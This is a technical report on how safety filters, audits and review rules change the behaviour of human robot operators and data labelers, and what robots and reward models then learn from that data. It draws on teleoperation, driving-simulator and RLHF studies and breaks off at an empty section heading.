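# How safety tools change the behaviour of people who give AI systems demonstrations and feedback

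## What stands between a person's judgement and the training data?

Many AI systems learn from people. Some people steer robots through household or factory tasks so that the robots can later do them alone. Others write example answers for chatbots, or choose the better of two answers. Developers collect these recordings, answers and choices as training data, the examples from which a model learns its behaviour. The tools used in this work include software that overrides dangerous commands to a robot arm, screens that warn about sensitive text, and audits that score finished work and delete what falls short. People usually know the tools are there and may work differently because of it.

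In this report, a guard is any tool that blocks, alters, flags or scores what a person does while producing data. Its boundary is the line between what it allows and what it stops. An operator is a person who controls a robot or vehicle, and a labeler is a person who classifies, rates or compares items.

Pouring coffee is a typical task for an operator. Fernando Flores can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup to train humanoid robots, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026). A labeler might see the same task as text, when a chatbot user asks how full to pour a guest's hot coffee.

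### Copying recorded behaviour

Imitation learning trains a machine to copy what a person did. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, the manual for a robotics software library, lists the steps in order as teleoperate, record, train and deploy. Teleoperating means controlling the robot directly, for instance with a headset, a hand controller or a second pair of robot arms. The recording, called a demonstration, combines camera video with the actions the operator took.

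*Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) sets out the usual mathematics. The dataset is a list of pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (s_N, a_N), where s is the situation the robot was in and a is the action the person chose there. Training adjusts the robot's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Every pair has the same weight. In the coffee task, s includes the camera's view of the cup and the angles of the robot's joints, and a is the next small turn of the wrist. If the operator always straightens the pot when the cup is four-fifths full, doing so becomes the most probable action at that point. The sum does not include her reason, which may be that she likes her coffee that way or that she had trouble with a filter the day before.

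### Learning from choices between answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is suited to training models for qualities that people recognise more easily than they define. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert divides the method into three stages. First, developers use examples of good answers to train a language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Then they collect comparisons between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. Finally, the language model produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

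Take two answers to the coffee question. Answer A recommends stopping a centimetre below the rim. Answer B warns about burns and recommends half a cup. A labeler picks A. The reward model assigns each answer a score r, and Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, gives the standard formula that links scores to choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers labelers chose score higher. In the last stage, another term penalises the language model for drifting too far from its starting point.

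Some of the labeler's judgement never reaches the training data, even without a guard. Labelers often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly record only which answer was preferred, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*. When several people have judged the same pair, developers also combine their judgements, for example by majority vote. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and other AI models supply much of the feedback that people once gave.

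### One pour, from the operator to the dataset

*RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure used to build a collection of 310,000 recordings of two-armed robots. An operator demonstrating how to pour coffee could follow the same procedure. A safeguard can act before she starts pouring, through the instructions she receives. The protocol requires her to return the arms to a home position and pause briefly before the recording stops, and she knows this rule and others like it before she lifts the pot.

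A guard can also act during the pour. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) defines a safety filter as a guard on a machine's controls that replaces an unsafe command with a safe one, usually the safe command closest to the original. The filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) also overrides human operators. When a person steers a robot to yank up an open bag of sweets by its base, the filter changes the motion and the sweets stay in the bag. With such a filter on the coffee robot, the operator might ask for a steep tilt (the commanded action) and get a shallow one (the executed action). Simpler limits have the same effect. Hugging Face notes that a cap on velocity may clip the action that reaches the motors. A project therefore has to decide which of the two actions to store.

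After the pour, the recording goes into a single file with the video and the robot's joint states. At the end of the day, Hou and colleagues check a random sample and send the collection team a list of problems. Quality-control staff then watch the remaining videos for twelve kinds of fault, including hesitation, a second attempt at a grasp, an unnecessary detour, excessive speed and a bump against a neighbouring object. They note the time and nature of each fault and mark the recording to be discarded, corrected or collected again.

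Other projects use blunter rules. In *IMBench* (2026), a reviewer rates each recording from 1 to 5, and any rated below 4 is discarded immediately. *COBALT* (2026), which gathered demonstrations from people using smartphones, kept only those within the 50th percentile for the length of the robot's path. The volume of data helps to explain these rules. Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) describes a centre where 40 trainers produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, about 500 each, all of which go through review, cleaning and annotation before training.

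### One comparison, from the labeler to the dataset

Lambert considers preference collection among the most opaque parts of RLHF, and few teams publish their procedure in full. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes its procedure in full. Crowd workers compared two actions by an AI assistant, such as two draft messages, and marked whether either one leaked private information or left out something relevant. The coffee question fits the same steps.

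Before starting, the labeler reads guidelines and one practice example. While she works, the form warns her about contradictory answers and sets a minimum length for her written reason. After she submits her choice, the screen shows an AI-generated analysis of which pieces of information appear in which response. The analysis contains no verdict on privacy, and she may revise her choice after reading it. Her first submission is a blind label, meaning she gives it before seeing any machine or reviewer verdict. Tamber and colleagues chose this order so the analysis could catch oversights without influencing the initial judgement.

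A language model then audits every written reason and flags those of low quality. The team reviews labelers with many flags by hand and, if it confirms the problem, removes the labeler and all of her labels. It also removes clearly rushed work and, after a check, answers marked "unsure". Suppose the labeler prefers the plain answer about the coffee and writes only that it answers the question. Her choice may be sound, but the explanation is thin, and enough thin explanations could lead the team to remove all of her labels. A labeler who suspects this has some reason to favour whichever answer is easier to write about.

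Other projects often delete data because annotators disagree or are unsure. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on the better output. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) drops a pair when the annotator cannot tell which response is better. Commercial buyers discard data too, and Lambert expects them to throw out a larger share of the early batches, while buyer and supplier are still settling what they want.

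### Removal by the tool and adaptation by the person

Suppose a finished dataset contains no cup more than four-fifths full. A safety filter may have stopped the pot when the operator tried to pour further. A reviewer may have deleted the file after she filled the cup to the rim. Or she may have stopped at four-fifths because she expected one of these things to happen. The dataset looks the same in each case, but in the first two a tool altered or removed a record, while in the third the operator acted differently because the tool was there.

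Evidence that a safety tool has changed the data lies outside the dataset. When a filter changes an action, a log of both the commanded and the executed action shows the difference. When a reviewer deletes a file, the project can at least count the deletion, and can restore the file if it kept a copy. But when an operator adapts by commanding a smaller pour herself, the robot executes it exactly, so the log shows no intervention and there is no demonstration of a fuller pour to restore. A fall in interventions is therefore ambiguous, because the operator may have become more skilful or may have given up on full cups.

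In practice the two effects reinforce each other. Hou and colleagues send their list of problems to the collection team so that operators will adjust. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that goes further, scoring each demonstration and giving the operator written advice for the next attempt. Such feedback is sensible if the criteria are right, because preventing bad demonstrations wastes less effort than deleting them, but if the criteria are wrong, it teaches people to repeat the error.

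Things other than guards also change how people work. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) explains that operators pause, take detours and correct themselves to cope with delayed video or a robot's limited reach. To attribute a change to a guard, one would want to compare the same task with and without it.

### Two ways to misplace a boundary

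A guard's boundary is too tight if it stops some acceptable behaviour and too loose if it allows some unacceptable behaviour. One guard can have both faults. For example, a rule that stops every pour at 80% is too tight for a heavy mug on a table and too loose for a shallow cup the robot must carry across a room.

A boundary that is too tight is harder to notice than one that is too loose. A reviewer may find the bad examples that a loose boundary leaves in the data, but the useful examples that a tight one excludes are no longer there to find. Excluding them reduces coverage, the extent to which the data include the situations the system will meet. For example, the rule against second grasps excludes fumbled grasps, which look like poor work. But a robot will sometimes fumble too, and a project that discards every such recording also discards the examples of recovery.

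Judging whether a guard's boundary is misplaced requires a standard independent of the guard. For coffee, the standard is simply whether the cup spills. For preferences, it depends on the labelers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Labelers may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide independent evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold some authority to decide as representatives of the public. An audit that deletes labels for departing from the designers' view makes sense in the first role, but in the other two it can delete the very judgements the designers sought from outsiders. The same audit might therefore be well placed in one project and too tight in another, and Coyne finds that projects rarely state which role they intend.

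### How people respond to a guard

People may respond to a safety filter by staying well short of its limit. Suppose a mug is safe up to 95% full, the filter stops the pour at 90%, and the operator, tired of interruptions, stops at 80%. The filter accounts for the missing pours between 90 and 95%, but the operator's own margin accounts for those between 80 and 90%, which the filter would have allowed. In writing and labeling, this habit is called anticipatory self-censorship, which means holding back something acceptable because one expects a guard or reviewer to object. A labeler does this when she thinks the plain answer about the coffee is better but chooses the one with the burn warning to avoid a flag.

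People may instead over-rely on the guard, taking less care because they expect it to catch mistakes. The operator tips the pot quickly and lets the filter stop it. Her executed actions may look fine even as her commanded actions get worse, and where the filter's boundary is too loose, the recording includes the spills.

A person may also adopt the guard's verdict as her own. After some weeks, the operator comes to think of a cup filled to 90% as full. The labeler sees a flag on an answer and sincerely judges the answer to be worse. When the verdict is on the screen before she decides, psychologists call its pull on her judgement anchoring. Adoption can produce the same label as self-censorship, but the labels should differ once the guard is gone, because someone who was only holding back still has her own view to return to, while someone who adopted the verdict has none, at least for a while.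 People presumably mix these responses, and a single operator could keep a wide margin with hot coffee and rely on the filter with cold water.

### Direct evidence and comparisons

Evidence about these responses is direct when it comes from people who were producing training or test data, such as operators recording robot demonstrations, or labelers classifying posts or rating a language model's answers. Even direct evidence can be irrelevant. The Maniformer study involved people collecting robot data, but their tools were control interfaces, not guards. Narayanan and colleagues did study a guard, in a pilot with three novice operators.

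Drivers with automatic braking use something very like a safety filter, and people who post on moderated platforms face flags and deletions. But drivers want to get somewhere and people who post want to be heard, while a paid operator has a quota and a reviewer, and a crowd worker may lose her place in the project. These pressures could make operators and crowd workers adapt more to safety tools than drivers or platform users do. These workers could also adapt less, because a labeler has less personal stake in her verdicts than a writer has in her own post.

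## What does a safety filter change in a robot demonstration and in the person giving it?

A safety filter changes a robot's motion according to a formula, but only experiments with people can show how operators react to the filter. Such experiments are rare, and most measured whether the robot or vehicle was safer. A safer result is not evidence that the operator has become more careful, because a filter can make a machine safer without any change in the operator.

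### The safe set and the last-resort override

Engineers designing a safety filter first define what counts as a failure, such as a collision. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds failures that depend on what the objects are. Its system prompts a large language model to identify unsafe positions, speeds and tilts from the names of the objects in the scene. For instance, a full cup of water may not pass over a laptop, but a dry sponge may. The boundary between safe and unsafe then depends on the language model's answers. A rule that a full cup must stay upright is sensible for carrying, but it would presumably be too strict for an operator demonstrating how to pour.

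The filter also has to look ahead, because a fast-moving cup may reach the laptop however hard the arm brakes. It therefore works with a safe set, which contains every situation from which some course of action avoids failure indefinitely. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, define the set through a value V for each situation x:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

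Here g(x) is the distance to failure in situation x, and it is negative once failure has happened. Taking action u in that situation leads to the situation f(x, u). V is the smallest distance to failure the machine will reach if it stays as far from failure as it can from now on. The safe set contains every situation in which V is zero or more.

The simplest filter is a last-resort override. While V is above zero, the robot executes whatever the operator commands. Once V reaches zero, a fallback program takes over and selects the action that keeps V as high as possible, regardless of what the operator wanted.

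The filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, which kept the sweets in their open bag, is an override of this kind. Fifteen times a second, a learned model predicts where the operator's command would lead, and the fallback program takes over if the predicted value is 0.3 or less. A threshold above zero leaves room for numerical errors and delays. In the trials, the filter stayed inactive when the operator lifted the bag by its open end. When the operator swung the bag from side to side by the closed end, the filter slowed the motion but let it continue. These trials illustrate what a filter does to commands, but the researchers did not measure whether the operator later pulled more gently, or harder because the sweets always stayed in.

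A learned filter's boundary can also be in the wrong place. The same researchers tested a filter on a simulated car, for which they could calculate the true safe set exactly. The filter wrongly classed 2.1% of all situations as unsafe and 0.3% as safe. They then trained a filter on data from a car that had only driven straight or turned left, and it classed situations as unsafe if the car needed to turn right to escape. An operator who learned to avoid those situations would be adapting to a gap in the filter's training data, not to any danger.

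### Choosing the allowed action closest to the command

An override waits until the last moment and then takes over completely. A filter based on a control barrier function (CBF) starts earlier and changes less. It limits how much of the remaining distance to danger the machine may use up in one step. In the version that Oh and colleagues tested, a computer solves this problem many times a second:

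choose u to minimise ‖u − u_h‖², subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

The commanded action is u_h and the executed action is u. Q(x, u) is the closest the machine would come to failure if it took action u now and acted as safely as possible afterwards. The setting γ lies between 0 and 1. Oh and colleagues used 0.7, so no single step may reduce the value by more than 30%. If the command already meets this condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

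Suppose an operator is moving a full cup towards a laptop, and the cup is 10 cm from the edge of the forbidden space above it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the arm can stop instantly, so that V is just the distance to the edge. The operator commands a step of 5 cm towards the laptop and 2 cm to the side, which can be written as (5, 2). This would leave 5 cm, but the condition requires at least 0.7 × 10 = 7 cm. The arm may therefore move forward by no more than 3 cm. The sideways movement brings the cup no closer to the laptop, so the closest allowed action is (3, 2). The size of the correction is the distance between the commanded and the executed action:

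√((5 − 3)² + (2 − 2)²) = 2 cm

With this kind of filter, whether a movement is allowed depends on the action as well as the robot's position. At 20 cm from the edge, the same 5 cm step would pass unchanged, because the filter allows steps of up to 6 cm there. An operator may therefore find it hard to say where the boundary is. A last-resort override would have allowed two full 5 cm steps and then taken over at the edge.

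The program that Oh and colleagues ran follows the formula, except that it searches only the straight line between the operator's command and the fallback program's action. Searching all possible actions with a learned, imperfect Q gave unsatisfactory safety results. Suppose the fallback action in the example is to retreat by 5 cm (−5, 0). The first allowed point on the line is then (3, 1.6), so the filter also reduces the sideways movement, which was harmless. A filter meant to change the command as little as possible can therefore still shift the executed action toward the fallback action in ways that safety doesn't require.

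### Which action goes into the dataset

If the operator keeps commanding 5 cm towards the laptop, the CBF filter shortens each step more than the last.

| Distance left | Commanded step | Executed step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 5 cm | 3 cm |
| 7 cm | 5 cm | 2.1 cm |
| 4.9 cm | 5 cm | 1.47 cm |

A robot that learns from the commanded steps will move 5 cm at a time, however close it is to the laptop. Without a filter, it would carry the cup over the laptop on its third step. Storing the commanded steps also makes the recording inconsistent, because the video shows the cup moving 3 cm when the stored action is 5 cm.

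A robot that learns from the executed steps will cover 30% of the remaining distance with each step, so it will slow down as it approaches the laptop. This is safer, but no person demonstrated it, and the robot has learned it from the filter's setting of γ. If the filter places the edge of the forbidden space 2 cm too far out, the robot will learn that error as well.

Executed actions also don't show whether an operator relies too much on the filter. If the operator commanded 8 cm each time instead of 5 cm, the last column would be the same, because 3 cm would still be the closest allowed first step.

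Storing both actions takes little space and lets developers calculate the size of each correction, train on either column, or leave out the steps that the filter changed. As with the smaller coffee pour, however, neither column shows whether an operator shortened a step in advance.

### Eighty-three drivers in a racing simulator

Oh and colleagues compared both kinds of filter in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing game, and described their work as the first systematic study of how people interact with safety filters. The 83 participants were unpaid university volunteers. On average, they had ordinary driving experience but had not raced. They drove with a steering wheel and pedals and shared the track with a slower car, which encouraged them to overtake.

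Twenty-nine people drove with the CBF filter, 29 with the last-resort override, and 25 with no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with their group's filter, if it had one, and then for another five minutes without help. Before the ten-minute session, all three groups heard only that they might receive AI assistance, which made it less likely that simply believing they had help would cause a difference between the groups. When a filter changed the driver's input, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of the change.

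The CBF filter was active for 30.3% of the session, against 19.7% for the override, but its corrections were smaller, averaging 0.184 against 0.305. As in the cup example, Oh and colleagues measured a correction as the distance between the commanded and executed actions. Here, each action had three parts (steering, throttle and brake), each on a scale from −1 to 1.

The drivers seem to have minded large corrections more than frequent ones. Those with the CBF filter reported a significantly stronger sense of control than those with the override, and did not differ significantly from unassisted drivers. In the override group, the sense of control fell from the first session to the second. Drivers also rated the override as less predictable than unassisted driving, but this is weak evidence because answers to the two questionnaire items on predictability were inconsistent with each other (a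 reliability of 0.175, where 0.7 is the usual standard). Lower predictability would make it harder to adapt, since people need some idea of where a boundary is to stay clear of it.

Drivers with the CBF filter had almost no accidents. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers and had fewer failures overall, although the difference in collisions with the other car was not significant. These results measure what the car did and don't establish whether the drivers changed their behaviour, because the filter could have kept the car on the track whether they braked earlier than before, later or at the same point.

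The researchers needed the drivers' raw inputs to calculate the corrections, so they could also have used them to study adaptation. They report the gap between raw and filtered input, but not how the raw input changed during the ten minutes. The gap alone cannot show adaptation. A large gap may come from a driver who has begun to brake late because the filter will help, or from a novice who never knew where to brake.

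The third session removed the filter to test for over-reliance. The unassisted group's average final-lap time fell with each session, probably through practice. Both filter groups were fastest in the second session, then slowed down without the filter and were slightly slower than the unassisted group in the third. None of these differences was statistically significant. Oh and colleagues interpret the pattern as a tendency towards over-reliance, with drivers learning less because the filter did part of the work.

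Lap times would be hard to interpret as a measure of over-reliance even if the difference were clearer. A driver might be slower because of weaker skills or because of a single accident, after which the game put the car back on the track at a standstill. Some drivers may have slowed down on purpose when the help stopped, which would be a sign of care. Ten minutes is also a short time to form a habit compared with a paid operator's working day. The racing study therefore gives a reason to look for over-reliance but does not establish that drivers became more or less careful.

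### Operators of a robot arm

Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, tested a filter on a task much closer to recording robot demonstrations. Operators of robot arms usually move a controller to where they want the robot's hand to be, and software uses inverse kinematics (IK) to calculate the joint angles that bring it there. Their filter, BarrierIK, adds a CBF condition to this calculation, so the arm follows the operator's hand as closely as it can while keeping its distance from obstacles.

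Ten volunteers used virtual-reality controllers to steer a simulated arm through clutter, pick up three cubes and put them in a basket. They did this with BarrierIK, with a softer method that only penalised closeness to obstacles, and with no obstacle avoidance. They used each option with and without a program that helped guide the hand towards the cubes. Each person made five attempts in each of the six set-ups. An attempt failed if it took more than three minutes or involved more than five collisions.

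The assistance program makes it harder to separate commanded actions from executed ones. It averaged the operator's target with its own, giving its own more weight when the two were close together. BarrierIK then converted the blended target into joint angles. A complete recording would therefore need the operator's target, the blended target and the final joint angles. Storing the blended target as the commanded action would attribute some of the program's adjustments to the operator.

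People succeeded in about 80% of attempts in most set-ups, and neither success nor overall workload ratings differed significantly between any two set-ups. BarrierIK without the assistance program had the fewest collisions, but with so few participants, Guler and colleagues don't claim that this result is statistically significant. Some people liked having no help best, while others preferred the assistance program combined with BarrierIK.

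The study does not show whether anyone became more or less careful. Guler and colleagues left out measures of how accurately and smoothly the arm moved under human control because they considered people too variable for such measures to be informative. That is reasonable when comparing filters, but some of that variation is what a study of adaptation would be trying to measure. With five attempts per set-up, one could check, for example, whether people took a wider path around the obstacles on the fifth attempt than on the first.

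In another part of the work, the arm followed the same scripted path through a shelf-like frame in every condition, with no person involved. It averaged 44 collisions without obstacle avoidance, 19 with the softer method and 17 with BarrierIK. A script does not adapt, so the whole improvement came from the software. A similar improvement in a study with human operators would not, on its own, show that the operators had changed their behaviour.

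### Operators of a four-legged robot

Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) focused on operators' own commands in an experiment described in *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance*. Ten people used a joystick to steer a four-legged robot past ten cylindrical obstacles in a laboratory. Each person completed two runs with full manual control, two with shared control, and a fifth that included ropes the robot's laser sensor could not detect.

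Under shared control, the robot planned a route of its own, with CBF conditions for avoiding obstacles, and blended its command with the operator's:

executed action = λ × robot's action + (1 − λ) × operator's action

The robot's share λ was 0.3, and it dropped to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick. This system is more than a safety filter, because it moves the robot towards the goal even when the operator does nothing.

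Operators gave the robot much less input under shared control than under manual control. They moved the joystick 42% of the time, down from 88%, and their effort, which Sambhus and colleagues define as the average squared size of the commands, fell by 51%. The robot's safety hardly changed. Its closest approach to the centre of an obstacle averaged 0.44 m under shared control and 0.45 m under manual control. It spent 1.8 seconds within half a metre of an obstacle under shared control and 1.5 seconds under manual control. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the robot did not touch an obstacle in any run.

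The operators were less active but not measurably less careful. Letting go of the joystick is sensible when the robot can walk to the goal alone. It would count as over-reliance only if it made people miss a danger they would otherwise have avoided. The ropes tested this, because only the operator could see them, and everyone got past them without a collision. But the test was small and easy, since the operators stood beside the course with a clear view and each had a single run with ropes. Nine of the ten said they would prefer shared control for long periods of work, such as eight hours a day, when attention seems more likely to lapse.

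Joystick recordings would make poor demonstrations in this case. The commanded action is zero more than half the time. A zero command stops the robot under manual control, but under shared control it may only mean that the operator is content with where the robot is going. A policy trained on these commands without data on what the robot contributed would learn to stand still in the middle of the course.

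Sambhus and colleagues also ran simulations in which a program replaced the operator and chose commands by a fixed rule. When this program chose nearly the best action at each step, the robot came within half a metre of an obstacle in all ten runs if the program steered alone, and in none with shared control. Real people showed no such improvement. They may have adapted in ways that offset some of the added safety, but there are simpler possible explanations. The simulated operator looked only one step ahead, and the share of control differed between the two experiments. The comparison is still a reason not to judge a filter by simulated operators alone.

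### What drivers do with the added safety

Driver assistance has been studied for longer, and the evidence that people adapt to it is clearer. Much of this research concerns haptic guidance, in which a motor gently turns the steering wheel to steer the car towards the middle of the lane. The driver can feel the force and resist it, so the guidance influences the driver's action, whereas a safety filter would replace it.

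Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, asked 24 people to drive a simulated car along a winding lane between cones that was only 40 cm wider than the car. The instructions were to drive normally while hitting as few cones as possible. Each person drove without steering guidance and with three forms of it. Continuous guidance was always on. A second form worked the same way but faded out between 125 and 130 km/h. The third, bandwidth guidance, started only when the software predicted that the car would be more than 20 cm off centre, which is roughly where it would begin to hit cones.

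| Condition | Average speed | Time above 125 km/h | Time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 105.7 km/h | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Continuous guidance | 113.3 km/h | 23.8% | 3.4% |
| Continuous, fading out at high speed | 106.4 km/h | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Bandwidth guidance | 108.3 km/h | 13.4% | 3.9% |

People drove significantly faster with continuous guidance than without it. The guidance acted on the steering wheel and not on the pedals, so the extra speed must have come from the drivers. Time off the road is harder to interpret because it reflects both the drivers' steering and the motor's help. Drivers stayed in their lane better, but a researcher who measured only lane-keeping would have missed that they also took more risk by speeding up. Robot studies could likewise measure behaviour that the filter doesn't control. If a filter limits only how close the arm may come to an obstacle,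 a change in how firmly the operator grips objects has to come from the operator.

The bandwidth guidance is the most relevant to safety filters, because it too does nothing until the person approaches a limit. Melman and colleagues conclude that a better design can prevent speeding while keeping the safety benefits, but the evidence for bandwidth guidance is weaker than this suggests. Drivers did not go significantly faster with it than without guidance, but their average speed was not significantly lower than with continuous guidance either. They may have adapted moderately or not at all. The evidence is clearer for the guidance that faded out at high speed, because drivers went significantly slower with it than with guidance that never faded. They had a reason to stay below 125 km/h, since they lost the help above that speed.

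A common explanation is that drivers balance safety against arriving sooner. When assistance makes driving easier or less risky, they use some of the gain to go faster. An operator with a daily quota of recordings also has a reason to hurry, so the explanation could apply to robot demonstrations, although none of the robot studies tested it. Melman and colleagues also report that some researchers think people adapt more to assistance they can notice. If so, a CBF filter's small corrections might cause less adaptation than an override's sudden ones.

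Most earlier findings suggest that drivers offset some of the benefit of a safety aid by taking more risk. Melman and colleagues cite 1996 observations by Sagberg and colleagues that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely than taxis without them. They also mention harmful adaptation to lane-departure warnings and collision-avoidance systems. However, Mars and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers with continuous steering guidance were no faster than a separate group without it. A small difference is harder to detect between separate groups because people differ so much in how fast they like to drive.

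Assistance can also create danger when it suddenly stops. In an experiment that Melman and colleagues describe, continuous guidance failed just before a curve, and drivers swerved dangerously from side to side. Speeding could not explain the swerving, because the simulator held their speed constant. The drivers had apparently become used to the steering wheel doing part of the turning. Bandwidth guidance reduced the problem, perhaps because drivers had steered by themselves most of the time.

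Other experiments measured only the combined result of the person's actions and the tool's. In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021), haptic guidance helped both attentive and distracted drivers finish a first lane change closer to the middle of the new lane, but it made no significant difference in a second lane change. The likely reason is mechanical, since drivers tended to overshoot in the first lane change and the guidance dampened the overshoot. The result doesn't show whether the drivers themselves steered any more or less carefully.

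The robot and driving experiments show little sign of the opposite response, where people keep a larger margin because a guard is there. But participants had little to lose if the guard intervened, while a paid operator might have to repeat the recording. Wide margins may well be common among paid operators, but these studies were not designed to detect them.

### Filters that adapt to their users

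A filter's boundary can change over time. Prabhakar and Billard (2022), in *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that people may accept more risk as they come to know and trust a robot. They propose filters that learn each user's preferences from demonstrations with safety labels and change as the user updates the labels. A fixed filter could still guard against physical harm. The paper contains no data on how preferences change.

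Loosening the filter makes sense for a user who was needlessly nervous at first and has since learned what the robot can do. It is riskier for a user who became confident because the filter kept preventing accidents. Loosening it would then remove the protection that produced the confidence, and people might take time to notice.

Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, analyse a similar loop in aircraft. Some systems adjust their assistance to the pilot's workload, which they estimate from how far and how fast the pilot moves the controls. If the assistance is faulty, it changes the aircraft's path and the pilot reacts. The system may then use this reaction to calculate new limits that allow the faulty assistance to continue. Uzun and Yildiz avoid the loop by running a model of the same pilot flying without assistance. They derive the limits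 from the model and keep the real aircraft close to the model's path.

In simulations of an F-16 fighter, this method stopped the limits from drifting. No real pilots took part, and the modelled pilot is well trained and never changes habits, which cannot be assumed of people who adapt. The principle still applies to robot demonstrations. A project that wants to adjust a filter to its operators needs to know how they work without it, because the filter already affects how they behave when it is on.

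### What a robot would learn from adapted operators

No single study reviewed here varies the filter, records how operators adapt to it and then trains a policy on their demonstrations. Oh and colleagues varied the filter but did not report how the drivers' raw inputs changed, and Sambhus and colleagues measured the operators' commands but did not train a robot on them. The effect of adaptation on what robots learn is therefore inferred from separate studies.

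An experiment in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* comes closest to testing the last link. An expert gave 100 demonstrations of lifting a bag of sweets by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so that nothing could fall out. A policy trained on these demonstrations often spilled most of the contents when it lifted an unsealed bag. A second policy, trained on 100 demonstrations in which the expert held an open bag by the middle, lost one sweet in 15 attempts. Adding the safety filter to the first policy reduced the number of attempts with a spill by 63.6%.

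The seal acted much as a safety filter does when a dataset records commanded actions. It made a dangerous movement harmless during recording, and the robot learned the movement without the protection. Operators who rely too much on a filter could unintentionally produce the same kind of data. In this experiment, however, the researchers chose the unsafe grasp on purpose, to get a bad policy on which to test their filter. The experiment shows what a robot can learn from careless demonstrations, but not how often a filter makes operators careless.

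## Can an operator's caution be learned as the safety limit?

A robot can also learn from operators who are too careful. This matters most when developers use demonstrations to find the safety limit, which they may do when the limit is hard to write down. For example, most drivers avoid tailgating, but few could state which combinations of speed and distance count as tailgating. Developers can record people avoiding such a failure even if they can't define it.

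In this section's hypothetical example, a robot arm carries cups past a laptop, and the true safe distance is 5 cm. The filter is too strict and stops the arm at 10 cm. Operators dislike the interruptions, so they stay another 3 cm away, and no recording shows a cup closer than 13 cm.

### Inferring a limit from a detour

Inverse constraint learning infers forbidden states from what a goal-seeking expert avoids. The learner is usually given the goal in advance as a reward, which scores how well a path does the task. If shorter paths score higher and every operator still carries the cup around the laptop, the straight path is probably forbidden. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) warn that many limits can explain the same behaviour, and that earlier methods often forbade everything the expert did not do.

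Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use the idea to build a safety filter. They start with demonstrations, a model of how the machine moves, and a reference controller, which is a program that heads for the goal and ignores safety. They then train two neural networks. The constraint function c gives each state a score, and a high score means forbidden. The second network is a control barrier function, which the filter uses to correct actions. Each round has four steps:

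1. The reference controller runs from random starting points, and c labels every state it visits as safe or unsafe.
2. The barrier function trains on these labels.
3. The reference controller runs again, this time with the new filter correcting its actions.
4. The constraint function trains to distinguish the states in these filtered runs from the states in the demonstrations.

In the first round c labels everything safe, so the program goes straight through whatever the experts avoided. The fourth step raises the score of those states, and the next filter keeps the program out of them. The rounds continue until the filtered program behaves much like the experts. Training in the fourth step minimises this loss:

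L = Σ (1 − c(x))² over filtered runs + Σ (1 + c(x))² over demonstrations

The first sum pushes c towards 1 wherever the program goes, and the second pushes it towards −1 wherever the experts go. Suppose the program visits a state p times and the experts visit it e times. If the network can fit each state separately, setting the derivative to zero gives the best score:

c = (p − e) / (p + e)

Yang and Sibai label a state unsafe when c reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.6 in two of their four simulations. At 0.6, a state counts as unsafe if the program visits it at least four times as often as the experts do.

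Near the laptop, the program takes the shortest path its filter allows and at some point passes at 11 cm. No operator ever does, so e is zero and c is 1, the same score as at 1 cm, where the cup is a real danger. The loss contains no measure of harm that could distinguish the two distances. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that if experts depart from the reference controller while they are still safe, the method can learn to forbid the safe states they skipped, which makes the learned limit too conservative. A project team could avoid this error by building the operators' preference for 13 cm into the reference controller, but the team would already have to know about that margin.

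Programs supplied all the demonstrations in the four simulations. In the simplest one, a robot crossed an open area with a round obstacle in the middle. The constraint function correctly marked the obstacle as unsafe, but it also marked distant areas that the 150 demonstrations had not visited. The resulting filter prevented every collision, and the robot reached its goal in 80.6% of runs, compared with 86.2% with a filter trained on the true safety labels. The demonstrator was the reference controller with a correct filter, so it left the direct path only when that filter required it. Learning from human operators who keep a margin would be harder.

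### Treating the edge of the data or rare actions as unsafe

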